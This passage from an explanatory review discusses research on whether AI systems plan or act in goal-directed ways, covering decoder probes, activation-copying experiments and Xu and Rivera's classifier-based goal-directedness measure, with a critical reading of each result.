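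The figures for longer sequences are well above random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that recovered only the first move could get some sequences of five right by repeating it. The test set had only 300 routes, so 7.3% is about 22 of them.

A more basic problem is that the model chose each move separately, after looking at the grid again. Its activity at the start may contain a map but no plan, and the decoder could be working out the later moves from that map. To check for this, the researchers tried decoders of different sizes. The largest did no better overall than the middle one, which is evidence that the decoder wasn't doing the navigation, but not proof.

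In the Sokoban network, the decisive test was to change the plan. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They copied the model's activity from one grid to the other. When they copied one layer at a time, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it when they copied the activity at the point where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. In 144 control cases where the move should have stayed the same, it did.

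Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across many layers. That seems plausible, but copying every layer replaces so much of the model's activity that it may just transfer a decision from one grid to the other. The experiment doesn't show that the recovered map or plan produced the decision, and Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open question.

### Do sparse rewards leave a trace?

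An observer might also look for signs of the kind of training that produces far-sighted behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that an agent has to look further ahead if only a few states give a reward. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- choose a policy completely at random;
- choose a random reward function, then a policy that is nearly optimal for it;
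- do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward in most states.

Xu and Rivera measure a policy's goal-directedness by dividing the probability that a more goal-directed method would produce it by the probability that a less goal-directed method would. This ratio is hard to calculate directly, so they train a classifier to guess which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

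The test used 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. Policies that came from a reward function stayed put less often, which was the most useful clue, and they tended to keep more states within reach. A simple classifier did about as well as a small neural network.

In the key example, the same score cannot distinguish between the four fixed rules for choosing a key after seeing the door's colour. If the reward for each combination of door and key is drawn independently from the same distribution, each rule is equally likely to be the best, so all four score 1, including the one that always takes the wrong key. Like the rule about repeated choices in planning, this measure works only in an environment where some policies make little sense for any goal.

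Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to the internal activity of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained versions of it on maths problems, using the prediction error for one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text (sparse), for ten tokens, or for all of them (dense). A classifier trained to separate the sparse and dense versions also worked on models trained with a different set of maths problems. It placed the ten-token models between the other two, though its training had included no such models. This result is better than the one Rajcic and Søgaard got from raw weights, but it shows how a model was trained, not which goal it has.

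It is also unclear whether the classifier detected anything related to distant outcomes. A training signal from one token in each text is sparse but not delayed, because the model is still scored only on its prediction of that token. The classifier may instead have detected how much feedback each model received. Xu and Rivera describe their results as preliminary.

An agent can learn to plan without sparse rewards. The Sokoban network did so even though it received a small penalty at every step and a point for each box it placed. Sparse rewards also don't guarantee planning, since an agent in the key example may learn only to match colours.
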